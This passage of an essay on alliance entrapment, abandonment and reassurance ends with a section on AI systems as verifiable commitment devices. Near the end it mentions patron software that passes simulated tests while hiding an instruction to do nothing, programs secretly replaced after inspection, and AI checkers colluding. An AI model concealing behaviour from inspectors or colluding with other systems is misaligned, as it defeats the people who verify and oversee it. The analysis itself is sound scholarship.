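Tongfi Kim drew the same distinction in *Why alliances entangle but seldom entrap states* (2011) and remarked that clear cases of entrapment are hard to find. As Onea summarises the sceptics' argument, a patron knows about the danger when it signs and insists on escape clauses. The protégé then has little reason to provoke a war, because it may end up fighting alone.

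The argument is more persuasive because the state with the most to fear from a reckless partner usually has the most say over the treaty. This follows from the expectation, for which Peh, Park and Paik (2026) cite Kim among others, that stronger allies fear entrapment more than abandonment and weaker allies fear abandonment more.

Escape clauses require a treaty, however. Onea argues that classic entrapment is most likely in informal partnerships, where the patron's commitment has no clear limit, and when the patron is competing with other great powers for the protégé's loyalty, so critics who search formal alliances are looking where it is least likely. His evidence is one war, the Crimean, but one good case is enough to show that entrapment can happen.

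Georgia had this kind of informal partnership with the United States. *Tangled up in rose?* (Alexander Lanoszka, 2018) uses Georgia's 2008 war with Russia to examine theories of entrapment. In April 2008, NATO declared that Georgia would one day become a member. In August, after weeks of clashes, Georgian forces attacked the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, and Russia invaded. The United States flew Georgian soldiers home from Iraq and sent aid, but it did not fight. Even if Georgia's leaders had been counting on American help, the war would be a case of emboldenment without entrapment. It also shows that a patron can refuse to fight when the adversary is a nuclear power and the protégé is not vital to it.

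### Costs that a list of wars leaves out

David Edelstein and Joshua Shifrinson think the critics have set an impossible test. In a 2018 chapter that Onea quotes, they write that rational states are not expected to fight wars against their own interests, so insisting on such a war would "define away the phenomenon of interest". According to McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, Jennifer Lind similarly argues that Beckley's definition excludes most meaningful entanglement, even though governments often cite their allies when they justify a war.

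Such a test can miss commitments that a state is drawn into without a war. Suppose, in the island story, that the landing of the fifty soldiers alarms the naval power, which permanently stations a fleet in the harbour and announces that it will defend the island too. The neighbour backs down, so there is no war to count, but the small state has tied up one of its patron's fleets and committed the patron to defending an island it cared nothing about.

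During the 1958 bombardment of Quemoy, Dulles and Eisenhower agreed that they would probably use nuclear weapons if Mao did not back down, according to The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025). Dulles doubted that the islands had much strategic value. Mao didn't invade, and the crisis is not among Beckley's five episodes. Whether or not it counts as entrapment, the United States took an enormous risk for its ally by coming so close to nuclear war over islands it hardly valued.

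Advocates of fewer American commitments also object to what alliances cost in peacetime. McCallion cites an estimate by Joshua Alley and Matthew Fuhrmann that each additional commitment has cost the United States between $11 billion and $21 billion a year on average. He also describes war games from 2014 and 2015 in which Russia overran the Baltic states within days. Defending those states properly would take many more troops, which McCallion thinks the United States would send mainly to keep its other NATO promises believable.

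These are real burdens, but most of them aren't entrapment. Estonia did not provoke Russia into threatening it, and a garrison there is meant to deter an attack. To count the garrison as a loss, we would also need to know what would have happened without it. The objection is strongest where an ally's own risky conduct made the patron adopt a larger aim, and nobody seems to have counted those cases.

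### How often allies keep their word

The 1958 crisis also appears in the statistics on abandonment, as a promise that the United States broke. Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, explains that researchers compile such statistics by listing the wars in which an ally's treaty should have taken effect, then checking whether the ally did what it had promised. The newest count is by Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025).

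| Study | Period | Promises counted | Share honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) | 1816–1944 | Several kinds, including defence and non-aggression | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) | 1816–2003 | Several kinds | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) | About two centuries | Alliances that a war brought into effect | About two-thirds |

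Part of the difference comes from the kind of promise, since a state can keep a non-aggression pact by doing nothing but has to go to war to keep a defence pact. Leeds, Long and Mitchell also left out wars that a treaty didn't cover, which is why their rate is about three times that of the earliest studies.

How often allies honoured their pacts varies even more by period. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data up to 1944 and 43 from 1945 to 2003. Her percentages imply that allies honoured their pacts in 36 of the earlier tests (61 per cent) but only 6 of the later ones (14 per cent).

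Governments are unlikely to have become so much less trustworthy just as they were signing more alliances and keeping them longer. Storm thinks the coding rules explain much of the fall in measured reliability. The rules count an alliance as tested only in a war between states with at least 500 battle deaths in a year, and an ally passes only if it joins the war by sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100. Supplying weapons, stationing warships offshore and making nuclear threats don't count. The rules also exclude the only time NATO has invoked Article 5, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because a terrorist group carried them out.

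Under these rules, the United States failed all five tests of its alliance commitments between 1945 and 2003. Two were the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, after which the Nationalists still held Taiwan and Quemoy. Another was the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. The other two came from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have kept its promise to one without fighting the other.

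Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also find that allies have been less reliable since 1945, especially in alliances with many members. They trace the low reliability rate of those alliances to a few closely related cases. One war involving a large alliance can produce several broken promises, since each member that stays out may count separately.

The sample is also skewed if, as Johnson and Wolford argue, adversaries mostly challenge states whose allies seem unreliable. Suppose that 90 of 100 allies would fight if called on, and that adversaries can roughly tell which ones. They attack the partners of 2 reliable allies and 6 unreliable ones. Allies then honour 2 promises out of 8, or 25 per cent, although 90 per cent of all allies would have fought. Wars tested only 19 per cent of the defence pacts in force after 1945, compared with 53 per cent before, so the recent record may be especially unrepresentative.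 The low rates are still informative for a protégé, though, because an adversary that has decided to attack despite the alliance may have good reason to expect that the ally won't fight.

### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Two days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Washington had known Israel was about to act, had expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, and had struck first to avoid higher casualties, according to Reuters' *Rubio says planned Israeli action against Iran prompted US strikes* (2026). Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026) noted that no other Trump official had so openly named Israel as a driving force behind the war.

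If Rubio's account is complete, this is entrapment, because Israel planned a risky attack and the United States joined in expecting to suffer the consequences either way. That conclusion depends on whether the United States would have stayed at peace without the Israeli plan.

There are good reasons to doubt that the United States attacked Iran only to protect its bases from retaliation for an Israeli strike. It had been building up forces in the region for weeks while it negotiated with Tehran, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump shares a new reason why the U.S. attacked Iran* (2026). Trump had earlier justified the strikes by saying that Iran was close to having missiles that could reach the United States. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the aim was to destroy Iran's missiles, missile production and navy and to keep it from ever having nuclear weapons. Those aims go far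 beyond protecting American bases. A government that wanted only to avoid retaliation could have pressed Israel to wait, as Washington did in 1991.

Rubio also had a reason to stress the Israeli plan. Just Security explains that he and others used it to argue that the threat from Iran was "imminent", which would let them describe the attack as self-defence. ABC News' *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026) presented his remarks as an explanation of why the United States acted when it did, and they are better evidence of that than of why it went to war at all. Israel's plan probably affected the date, but whether the United States would otherwise have attacked later depends on how the negotiations would have gone.

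Entanglement doesn't fit because it requires an obligation, and Israel is not among the countries that Defense Priorities, a Washington research group, lists as having a defence treaty with the United States. A study based on formal commitments, like Beckley's, would probably not count this case. Chain-ganging doesn't fit either, because Israel was not facing a defeat that the United States could not accept.

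Emboldenment is more plausible. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and the United States joined in. The Strategist treats this as an earlier case of an ally pulling the United States into war. Israeli leaders therefore had some reason to expect American help the second time. A historian would need to know what they said to one another before that attack to show that this expectation changed their plans.

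The same war tested a defense pact between Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. In September 2025 the two had agreed that aggression against either "shall be considered an aggression against both", but the clause doesn't specify how the other must respond. Iran answered the American and Israeli attack by striking several Gulf states, including Saudi Arabia. Middle East Eye reported that Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said he had raised the pact with his Iranian counterpart. In mid-March Stratfor's *In a War With Iran, the Pakistani-Saudi Defense Pact Has Limits* (2026) predicted that Pakistan would offer only defensive and technical support, because it feared Iranian retaliation and sectarian trouble at home and was already fighting the Afghan Taliban.

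Pakistan sent fighter jets and support aircraft to a Saudi base in April, Fortune (2026) reported. It also brokered a two-week ceasefire between the United States and Iran, according to The New Arab's *Why did Pakistan deploy military personnel, fighter jets to Saudi Arabia?*

Whether this was abandonment depends on what Saudi Arabia had expected. Under Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rules, jets that arrive but don't fight would not count as help unless at least 1,000 troops came with them. But AP's *Pakistan says new defense pact with Saudi Arabia and Turkey* (2026) reported that Saudi Arabia signed another defence agreement with Pakistan in August, which also included Turkey. A government that felt deserted would have been unlikely to do that so soon, so the rules would probably be wrong to classify this as abandonment.

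### What doubt about American protection costs

Some alliance scholars argued in 2025 that doubt about American protection should make allies more cautious, reducing moral hazard, but could also lead them to deny the United States the use of their bases, ports and airspace. In the 1991 Gulf War, allies flew fewer than 15 per cent of the coalition's air missions against Iraqi forces, but most American air power depended on access to their territory. An ally that lets American bombers take off from its territory risks retaliation, and it has less reason to accept that risk if it doubts the United States would defend it.

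The caution may not last, because allies that doubt Washington's commitment will build up their own forces, and well-armed allies can start a crisis without consulting anyone.

*Fit for Purpose?*, by Preble, Grieco and Ashford, suggests that American access to allied bases is already limited. In its 2025 survey of foreign policy experts in 26 allied and partner countries, only 24 per cent expected their country to let the United States use its bases for lethal strikes elsewhere, and 19 per cent expected it to join in combat. The percentages are rough, because the survey preceded the Iran war and relied on experts recommended by colleagues. They also can't show that doubt about American protection is the cause. Preble and colleagues found that allies fear entrapment in American wars as much as they fear abandonment, and a government that fears entrapment might refuse access even if it trusted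 the American guarantee. Iran's strikes on the Gulf states will have given such governments another reason to refuse.

Losing access would make it harder for the United States to defend Taiwan or South Korea, which could weaken deterrence there. It would also make some wars of choice harder to fight, and anyone who shares Beckley's worry about self-entrapment might welcome that. But one ally's refusal may not stop a determined patron. In 2003 Turkey would not let American troops invade Iraq from its territory, and they invaded from Kuwait instead.

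## Survey experiments on abandonment and reassurance

An ally can fear abandonment for decades without ever being attacked. Treaties and war records don't measure that fear, but survey experiments can. Researchers randomly assign people to groups that read different versions of a text, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large enough, differences in their answers should come from the text rather than from differences between the people in each group.

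### What reassures an ally's public

*Reassuring allies in times of crisis* (Suh 2025) tested which American actions during a crisis make South Koreans feel safer from a North Korean attack. Conventional and nuclear military signals made them feel safer, as did diplomatic statements of support, but diplomatic proposals to North Korea did not.

The result for statements is surprising, since a patron gives up little by making them. One explanation is Trager's argument that moral hazard makes such statements credible. The result for proposals partly fits Snyder's view that conciliating the adversary worries the ally, but a proposal can fail to reassure people without alarming them.

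*Does a patron state's hardline posture reassure the public* comes closer to testing Snyder's view. It surveyed Japanese voters before and after the 2019 Hanoi summit, where Donald Trump declined to compromise with North Korea over its nuclear programmes. People felt less threatened after the summit, especially those who feared that the United States would abandon Japan. However, respondents were not randomly assigned to answer before or after the summit, so other news may explain part of the change.

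Some publics prefer milder support. *Credibility in crises* (Sukin and Lanoszka 2024) reports an experiment in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Respondents evaluated four American responses: military deployments, summit diplomacy, economic sanctions and public restatements of the security guarantee. They favoured sanctions and restatements, partly because these helped to limit the risk of escalation. Scholars of deterrence often dismiss both measures.

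This is consistent with Suh, who measured how safe people felt rather than which policy they preferred. A Pole might feel safer with an American brigade nearby and still prefer sanctions while Russian troops are fighting across the border. But it suggests that weak allies may fear more than abandonment, contrary to the usual view.

### When the patron's leader looks unreliable

Leppo tested how South Koreans would react to an unreliable leader in a patron state. The survey began with 1,268 people, and Leppo analysed the answers of 642 after removing incomplete and inattentive responses. Participants read about a global power, Country A, that protected a smaller Country B on terms nearly identical to those of the American treaty with South Korea.

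Participants then read a randomly assigned account of Country A's latest election. In the control version, the incumbent won and talked about infrastructure, health care and education. In a second version, a new leader won after an honest campaign and praised alliances. In a third, the winner had run a chaotic and dishonest campaign and called alliances "only valuable to the extent they support our interests".

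The leader who praised alliances made no clear difference to answers compared with the incumbent, but the unreliable leader did. The last column of the table, calculated from Leppo's published coefficients, shows how the unreliable leader changed the odds of a more favourable answer to each statement. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled, and 0.5 means they halved.

| Statement | Share agreeing, all versions | Change in odds under the unreliable leader |
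|---|---|---|
| B can trust A to come to its aid | 69% | × 0.41 |
| The alliance keeps B secure | 80% | × 0.46 |
| B should renegotiate the alliance | 68% | × 1.6 |
| B should reduce its military integration with A | 49% | × 2.0 |
| B would be safer if it restricted A's right to station forces | 45% | × 1.9 |
| B would be safer if the treaty said more exactly when A must help | 83% | × 0.67 |
| B should build up its own military | 88% | No clear change |

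These answers should worry a patron that hopes to keep its ally cautious by leaving it in doubt about its support. Doubt made South Koreans keener to cut back the bases and joint commands that help a patron restrain its ally. The patron might get a more cautious ally for a while, but later have fewer ways to stop it in a crisis.

Leppo had expected doubt to increase demand for precise treaty terms, in line with the argument about treaty design. Doubt instead reduced that demand somewhat, although most people still wanted more precision. Respondents may have thought that no wording would bind such a leader. We can infer little from the lack of change on military spending, because nearly everyone already wanted more of it.

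The unreliable leader was both dishonest and sceptical of alliances, so the experiment can't show which trait caused the damage. A leader who was honest but sceptical might have a different effect. Leppo also ran the survey during the unrest that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in December 2024. Leppo thinks many participants pictured Trump and the United States.

Reminding people of a real desertion may matter less. *Japanese More Confident than Americans in US Power*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, describes a survey that mentioned the 2021 American withdrawal from Afghanistan to only some Japanese respondents, to see whether it affected their confidence in American commitments. The Council headed the result "No Afghanistan Hangover for Japan". This is some evidence against the common belief that deserting one partner frightens all the others.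 However, most respondents had presumably heard about the withdrawal already, so the reminder may have told them nothing new. Afghanistan also had no defence pact with the United States, so Japanese voters had reason to consider their own position different.

### What makes a patron's public feel bound

A protégé has more reason to fear desertion if the patron's voters would accept it. In another experiment, Leppo asked students at the University of Georgia to imagine that the United States had promised to defend a small country, and analysed answers from 473 of the 1,162 participants. Leppo randomly varied whether students read that the adversary was rapidly building up its forces, and whether the treaty stated precisely when and where the United States had to help.

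The students rated their agreement with several statements from 0 to 100. When the treaty was precise, their agreement that desertion would harm America's reputation rose by about 10 points, as did their agreement that the United States must keep its promise. A greater threat raised their agreement about reputation by about 5 points but had no clear effect on their sense of obligation.

Leppo then told some students that the ally had repeatedly asked the United States to reduce its military presence and wanted more control over its own security. Others read that the ally wanted to keep existing arrangements. Agreement that the United States would feel compelled to honour its commitment was 5.2 points lower in the first group.

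Together with the South Korean answers, this suggests how an alliance could break down. Doubt about the patron leads the protégé to seek more independence, which weakens the patron's sense of obligation and gives the protégé better reason to doubt. But 5 points is a small effect, and no group was told that the ally had made no request. The gap may therefore partly reflect goodwill towards an ally that asked American troops to stay.

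Leppo excluded 242 cases in which the answers varied unusually little, which may also have enlarged the effects. These cases probably include people who read the new information and didn't change their minds. Leppo reports that the results for the full sample point the same way and remain statistically significant, though their size varies.

Protégés often ask for troops as well as treaties. A tripwire force is too small to stop an invasion, but the deaths of its soldiers are supposed to make the patron fight. According to *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), Schelling made the classic case for such forces in 1966, with the American garrison in West Berlin as his example. He asked what 7,000 American troops could do against the Soviet army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought the United States could not stay out of the war after that.

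Musgrave and Ward, in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), tested whether Americans would react as Schelling expected. In two experiments, they varied whether participants read about an attack on American troops stationed abroad. Reading about an attack raised support for escalation only modestly, and the answers suggested that participants were motivated more by revenge than by concern for America's reputation. A public that wants revenge might be satisfied with a few air strikes that do nothing to recover an ally's territory.

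Musgrave and Ward published *The Tripwire Effect* on the same question in 2023. The Cato Institute presents their research as showing that reliance on tripwires is misguided. In 2021, Musgrave and Ward concluded more cautiously that, pending further research, people should be less confident that stationed troops commit the United States to fight.

A survey reported in HotAir's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018) tested whether the presence of American troops in a country under attack made Americans more willing to defend it. This is a slightly different question from how Americans react to the troops' deaths.

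| What participants read | Change in support for intervention |
|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops were there, rather than none | About +3 points |
| Tens of thousands were there, rather than none | About +3 points |
| The country had an alliance treaty with the United States | About +5 points |
| Success was about as likely as failure, rather than almost certain | About −6 points |
| The intervention would probably fail, rather than almost certainly succeed | About −15 points |

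If these figures are roughly right, an adversary that can make a rescue look hopeless will influence American opinion more than a garrison or a treaty can. *The Truth About Tripwires* describes how an adversary might do this by seizing territory quickly and digging in before help arrives. A force large enough to slow the invasion would make that harder, regardless of what voters thought about revenge.

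Other experiments have found that deaths increase disapproval of a leader who backs down from a threat. In a study by Michael Tomz, Americans read about a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more strongly if they read that 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. But people can disapprove of a broken threat without wanting a war. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and soldiers in Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not demand a wider intervention, and American forces withdrew from both countries.

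Military signals may therefore reassure an ally's public more than they commit the patron's public. Suh found that such signals made South Koreans feel safer, while Musgrave and Ward found that even attacks on American troops moved American opinion only a little. A protégé that overestimates its patron's resolve is in danger if its adversary doesn't make the same mistake. American leaders might still fight for reasons of their own, since opinion polls don't determine their decisions.

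### Whether reassurance makes an ally bolder

An ally that feels safer won't necessarily take more risks. In the worked example, the protégé values war at 0.2 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is the probability of help. Suppose a statement of support raises the protégé's estimate of *q* from 0.3 to 0.5. It will now refuse to hand over a tenth of the territory, which it would have conceded before, but it still does better by keeping its half than by starting a war. If the statement instead raises its estimate to 0.7, it will demand more territory. Its citizens would report feeling safer in both cases, but the patron's statement would lead the protégé to provoke only in the second.

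To test emboldenment, researchers therefore have to ask people what they want their government to do, and few experiments on reassurance do this. The most direct is *Does the US Really Embolden its Allies?* (2025), a survey experiment in Japan on whether a patron's signals of commitment encourage a junior partner to be more aggressive in its own disputes. Japan suits the question because it controls the Senkaku Islands, which China claims, but also claims islands held by Russia and South Korea. Support for pressing Japan's claims against Russia and South Korea harder would come closer to what patrons fear than support for a firmer defence of the Senkakus, which would show a willingness to resist.

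A Japanese experiment from March 2026 bears on the opposite danger, that a patron might draw its protégé into a war. Stanford Japan Barometer's *Energy Security Nudges Japanese Opinion on Military Deployment in Iran* (2026) reports that support for sending Japanese forces increased when people read arguments about Japan's dependence on imported energy, but not when they read arguments citing the alliance with the United States. The energy arguments increased support even among people who also read that diplomacy was the right response, though opposition to a deployment persisted.

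At least for the Japanese public, then, national interest was a better argument for joining the war than loyalty to an ally. This fits Beckley's finding that allies usually fight together because they want the same thing. The war is only a mild test of loyalty, though, because Japan's treaty with the United States doesn't oblige it to fight in Iran. An attack on American bases in Japan would be a harder test.

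### From survey answers to government decisions

Participants in these experiments usually read a short description and answered at once, whereas a government in a crisis receives private assurances, intelligence reports and conflicting advice for days. The adversary in a survey also does not react. An American bomber flight might reassure South Koreans one day, then frighten them the next if North Korea responds with a missile test.

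Leaders may also think differently from voters. Leppo relies on research by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who found that experimental treatments generally move elites and the public in the same direction and by similar amounts. *How Do Foreign Policy Experts Think About Allies?*, an experiment by Oktay, Poast and colleagues, found that American foreign policy experts care about formal alliances, but only up to a point. This makes it more plausible that treaties influence policymakers as well as voters, though experts who give advice don't face the choice Lee Myung-bak faced after the shelling of Yeonpyeong.

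Much of this research also comes from South Korea, Japan and the United States, and people elsewhere may respond differently to the same signal. *Winning Hearts and Minds?* uses surveys from 24 countries after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. It explores when American restraint reassures people and when a show of resolve does, and links the difference partly to what they already believed about the use of force.

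Emboldenment is also unlikely to be strongest in South Korea and Japan. In the dispute data, it appeared most clearly among revisionist states with unconditional promises of help. The American treaties with South Korea and Japan cover only attacks from outside, and for decades the United States has been able to withhold a great deal from both governments if they ignore its advice.

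## Promises that machines can verify

In the worked example, a patron that promised help only against a first strike deterred the adversary without emboldening the protégé. Trager objected that nobody would believe the condition, because a patron that needs the protégé's harbour will fight for it whoever started the war. Outsiders can't check whether a cabinet would keep to such a condition, but they can read a computer program before it runs. If governments let AI systems control some of the help they promise, allies and enemies could check in advance what would trigger it.

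### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applied this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. Now suppose each player instead submits a program that can read the other program's text before choosing. If both submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both get 2. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

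The method works for any number of players if each program also punishes anyone who submits a different program. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any combination of strategies that gives every player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to hurt it.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved a more general result in *A commitment folk theorem*. Folk theorems show how wide a range of outcomes self-interested players can sustain. The paper treats programs, contracts and hired agents as devices that choose a player's action. Conditional promises can be circular. If two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other side's device, not to the action that device produces. Players in their model can also decline to commit.

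Their devices can also draw lots. Each side submits a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and the device adds the two and drops the whole-number part of the sum. If the patron submits 0.7 and the protégé 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3. Neither can shift the odds as long as the other picks at random. A patron could use this to make the kind of probabilistic promise Benson proposed, by having the device send help whenever the result was below 0.4. The patron could not ignore the draw unless it could override the device.

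The theorems do not determine which bargain the parties would reach. In the worked example, the protégé could secure 0.2 of the territory by fighting alone, and the adversary could secure 0.1 by fighting both allies. Leaving aside the patron's own costs, conditional devices could therefore sustain any border that gives the protégé between 0.2 and 0.9. Kalai and colleagues accept that choosing among so many equilibria takes a great deal of coordination.

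### Beyond identical copies

Governments that write their own software can't rely on programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls the equilibria between such programs "extremely fragile", because two slightly different versions of the same program will defect against each other.

One solution is a program that searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. When two such programs meet, each seems to need the other's decision first, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both will find a proof and cooperate if they can search long enough. Another solution is a program that simulates the other and copies what it does. It occasionally cooperates without running a simulation, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.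 If it does so 5 per cent of the time, the chain of simulations lasts about 20 steps on average.

Simulation is harder with three parties, as in an alliance facing an adversary. A program that simulates two others starts nearly two new simulations at each step, so the simulations multiply faster than they stop. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, solve this by giving every program the same random signal to tell it when to stop. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Patron, protégé and adversary would therefore need a source of random numbers that they all trusted.

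*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a more practical method, in which language models read the other side's code and infer what it is meant to do. This avoids formal proofs, but a model can misread code, and an adversary has a strong incentive to write code that misleads it.

### Disclosing secrets on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton apply conditional commitment to private information. Suppose the protégé in the worked example knows that its patron will help, but the adversary doesn't. The adversary makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it thinks help is less than about 71 per cent likely, its best offer is only 0.2, which a protégé without help would accept. This protégé refuses because it is sure of help, and the two fight.

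The protégé could prevent this by showing the adversary its war plans, but the plans might also reveal where the patron's ships are waiting. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, a country can prove its strength only by letting in inspectors, who will also discover its weak point, so it reveals nothing and war follows. A conditional device solves the problem by disclosing the information only to an opponent whose own device is already bound to make an acceptable offer and not exploit the weak point. The country would not need the condition if it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, because a strong country would offer the proof and its opponent would take silence as a sign of weakness.

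Software may have another advantage over human inspectors. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that an AI system could commit to erasing what it learns, while people can't forget at will. An adversary that could verify that such a system would report only whether a missile had been launched might let it examine its missile bases.

In 2022, DiGiovanni and Clifton described these abilities as beyond existing systems and presented their theorem as an upper limit on what cooperation could achieve. The program they designed to implement it is also slightly exploitable, because it occasionally cooperates without checking the other side.

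### How accurate the trigger must be

Suppose a device sends the patron's help only when it finds that the adversary struck first. Let *f* be the chance that it wrongly attributes the protégé's strike to the adversary, and *g* the chance that it wrongly attributes the adversary's strike to the protégé.

A protégé that strikes first wins with probability 0.3 + 0.5*f*, so after its war cost of 0.1 a strike is worth 0.2 + 0.5*f*. That is no better than keeping its half of the territory as long as *f* is at most 0.6. A strike is worth 0.1 + 0.5*g* to the adversary, which is no better than its own half as long as *g* is at most 0.8. In general, the status quo holds if

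*f* ≤ (*s* + 0.1 − *p*) / *r* and *g* ≤ 1 − (*s* − 0.1 − *p*) / *r*.

These limits are generous. Even a device that tossed a coin would satisfy both, because it would amount to an ambiguous promise with a 50 per cent chance of help. Other assumptions leave less room for error:

| Change to the worked example | Highest *f* that keeps the peace | Highest *g* that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.8 |
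| The patron's help adds 0.65 instead of 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| The protégé holds 0.3 of the territory instead of 0.5 | 0.2 | Any |
| The protégé holds 0.7 of the territory instead of 0.5 | Any | 0.4 |

When the protégé holds only 0.3, neither side would attack even without a patron. A device that blamed the wrong side more than a fifth of the time would then create a new danger. The patron needs the most accurate device when its protégé holds little and has the most to gain from war.

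The rule for unclear evidence also matters. Suppose the device never blames the wrong side but sometimes can't tell who struck first. If it helps unless it can prove the protégé guilty, a protégé that strikes first gets help in every unclear case, so the base example stays peaceful only if at most 60 per cent of cases are unclear. If it helps only when it can prove the adversary guilty, the limit is 80 per cent. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about programs that search for proofs. A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect loses to one that defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate.

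### Provocation without a strike

Even a device that never made a mistake would leave the protégé a lot of room to expand. If the protégé had no patron, the adversary would attack once the protégé held more than 0.4 of the territory. If help were certain, the adversary would tolerate a share of up to 0.9. The protégé could therefore take much more territory through steps that don't count as a strike, such as the landing in the island story. If the neighbour then shelled the soldiers, the device would correctly identify the neighbour as the attacker and send help.

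The protégé would also bargain harder, as it does whenever help is certain. It would gain by being attacked, since its payoff is 0.7 from a war the adversary starts and only 0.5 from peace, so it has a motive to provoke the adversary into attacking first. An adversary that understands this will not attack, but one that hopes to shift the blame, or is under pressure at home to retaliate, may do so. Knopf warned of a similar "blame game" in Crawford's pivotal deterrence.

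The patron could widen the trigger so that landings, blockades or mobilizations also count as first strikes. Someone would then have to define them precisely, and the two sides would disagree about whether a patrol in disputed waters was an attack. Treaties often leave such questions open, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists incomplete specification among the weaknesses of legal contracts. A program will produce an answer in every case, but possibly one that none of its designers intended. In Georgia in 2008, the device's verdict on who struck first would also have depended heavily on when in the weeks of clashes it started counting.

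The theorems avoid this difficulty because their programs respond to other programs, which they can read in full, whereas a defence promise has to respond to events at sea or on a border. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for smart contracts, which are agreements that a program on a shared digital ledger carries out automatically. A smart contract can't enforce an agreement about physical facts without a reliable digital source for them.

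### Faked evidence and hidden code

A device that relies on evidence gives both sides a reason to fake that evidence. Suppose *f* is normally 0.1 and a first strike is worth 0.25 to the protégé. If staging an incident raised *f* to 0.7, a strike would be worth 0.55. The protégé would then do better than in peace, provided the staging reduced its payoff by less than 0.05. The adversary could gain in the same way by raising *g*. On 31 August 1939 German agents posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, and the next day Hitler cited border incidents to justify invading Poland. The deception fooled few foreign governments, but software that relied on a few sensors or official reports might be easier to fool.

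Chan and colleagues propose linking AI agents to the people or companies legally responsible for them. This might help trace an attack by a registered agent, but an attacker that wanted to hide could use an unregistered one.

The code may also change after the other side has read it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the stable outcomes (leaving aside random choices) are exactly those of the ordinary game without readable programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect, because a program can reward or punish only what it can observe, and a player that can secretly replace a cooperative program with one that defects will do so.

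Testing a program from outside doesn't solve this, because a patron's system could pass a thousand simulated attacks on its protégé and still contain an instruction to do nothing in a real one. To rule this out, inspectors would need to read the code and confirm that the patron is running that version. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical, and armed forces have a particular reason to refuse, since an enemy could search the code for weaknesses.

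Partial transparency can still help. Duclaux and colleagues simulated prisoner's dilemmas between eight programs that had varying amounts of information about each other. More information generally led to more cooperation, except in narrow ranges where the programs knew little. The researchers see this partly as a danger, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude instead. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that better cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. An alliance exists to cooperate against an outsider, so an adversary may find a more dependable alliance more threatening.

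### Who can release the patron

A device that the patron can switch off adds nothing to the patron's promise. Chan and colleagues give switching off an agent as an example of how a user could escape a commitment that depends on the agent's behaviour. The device must therefore control something the patron can't take back, such as money held by a third party.

A patron that would lose 0.4 by fighting and 0.3 by deserting its protégé will stay out of the war. If it would also forfeit a bond worth 0.15 for deserting a protégé that had been attacked, it would lose 0.45 by deserting, so it would fight. The patron will want its bond back when the war comes, but the protégé will refuse to release it.

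A bond designed to restrain the protégé works less well. Suppose, as before, that the patron would lose 0.2 by fighting and 0.25 by losing the protégé's harbour, so that it fights even when its other allies would forgive desertion. If the patron had to forfeit a bond of 0.1 for helping a protégé that struck first, its loss from fighting would rise to 0.3 and it would stay out. However, once the protégé has attacked, both allies will want to cancel the bond, the patron to save the harbour and the protégé to get help. The bond therefore restrains the protégé only if the adversary, or a third party that neither ally can sway, must also agree to release it. Few governments seem likely to give an enemy that kind of power over their help to an ally.

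### When the trigger is wrong

Binding a patron more tightly also makes mistakes harder to correct. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it makes threats and extortion more effective too. They add that an agent might use commitment devices to shift risks onto others and then behave irresponsibly, which is the moral hazard that patrons fear.

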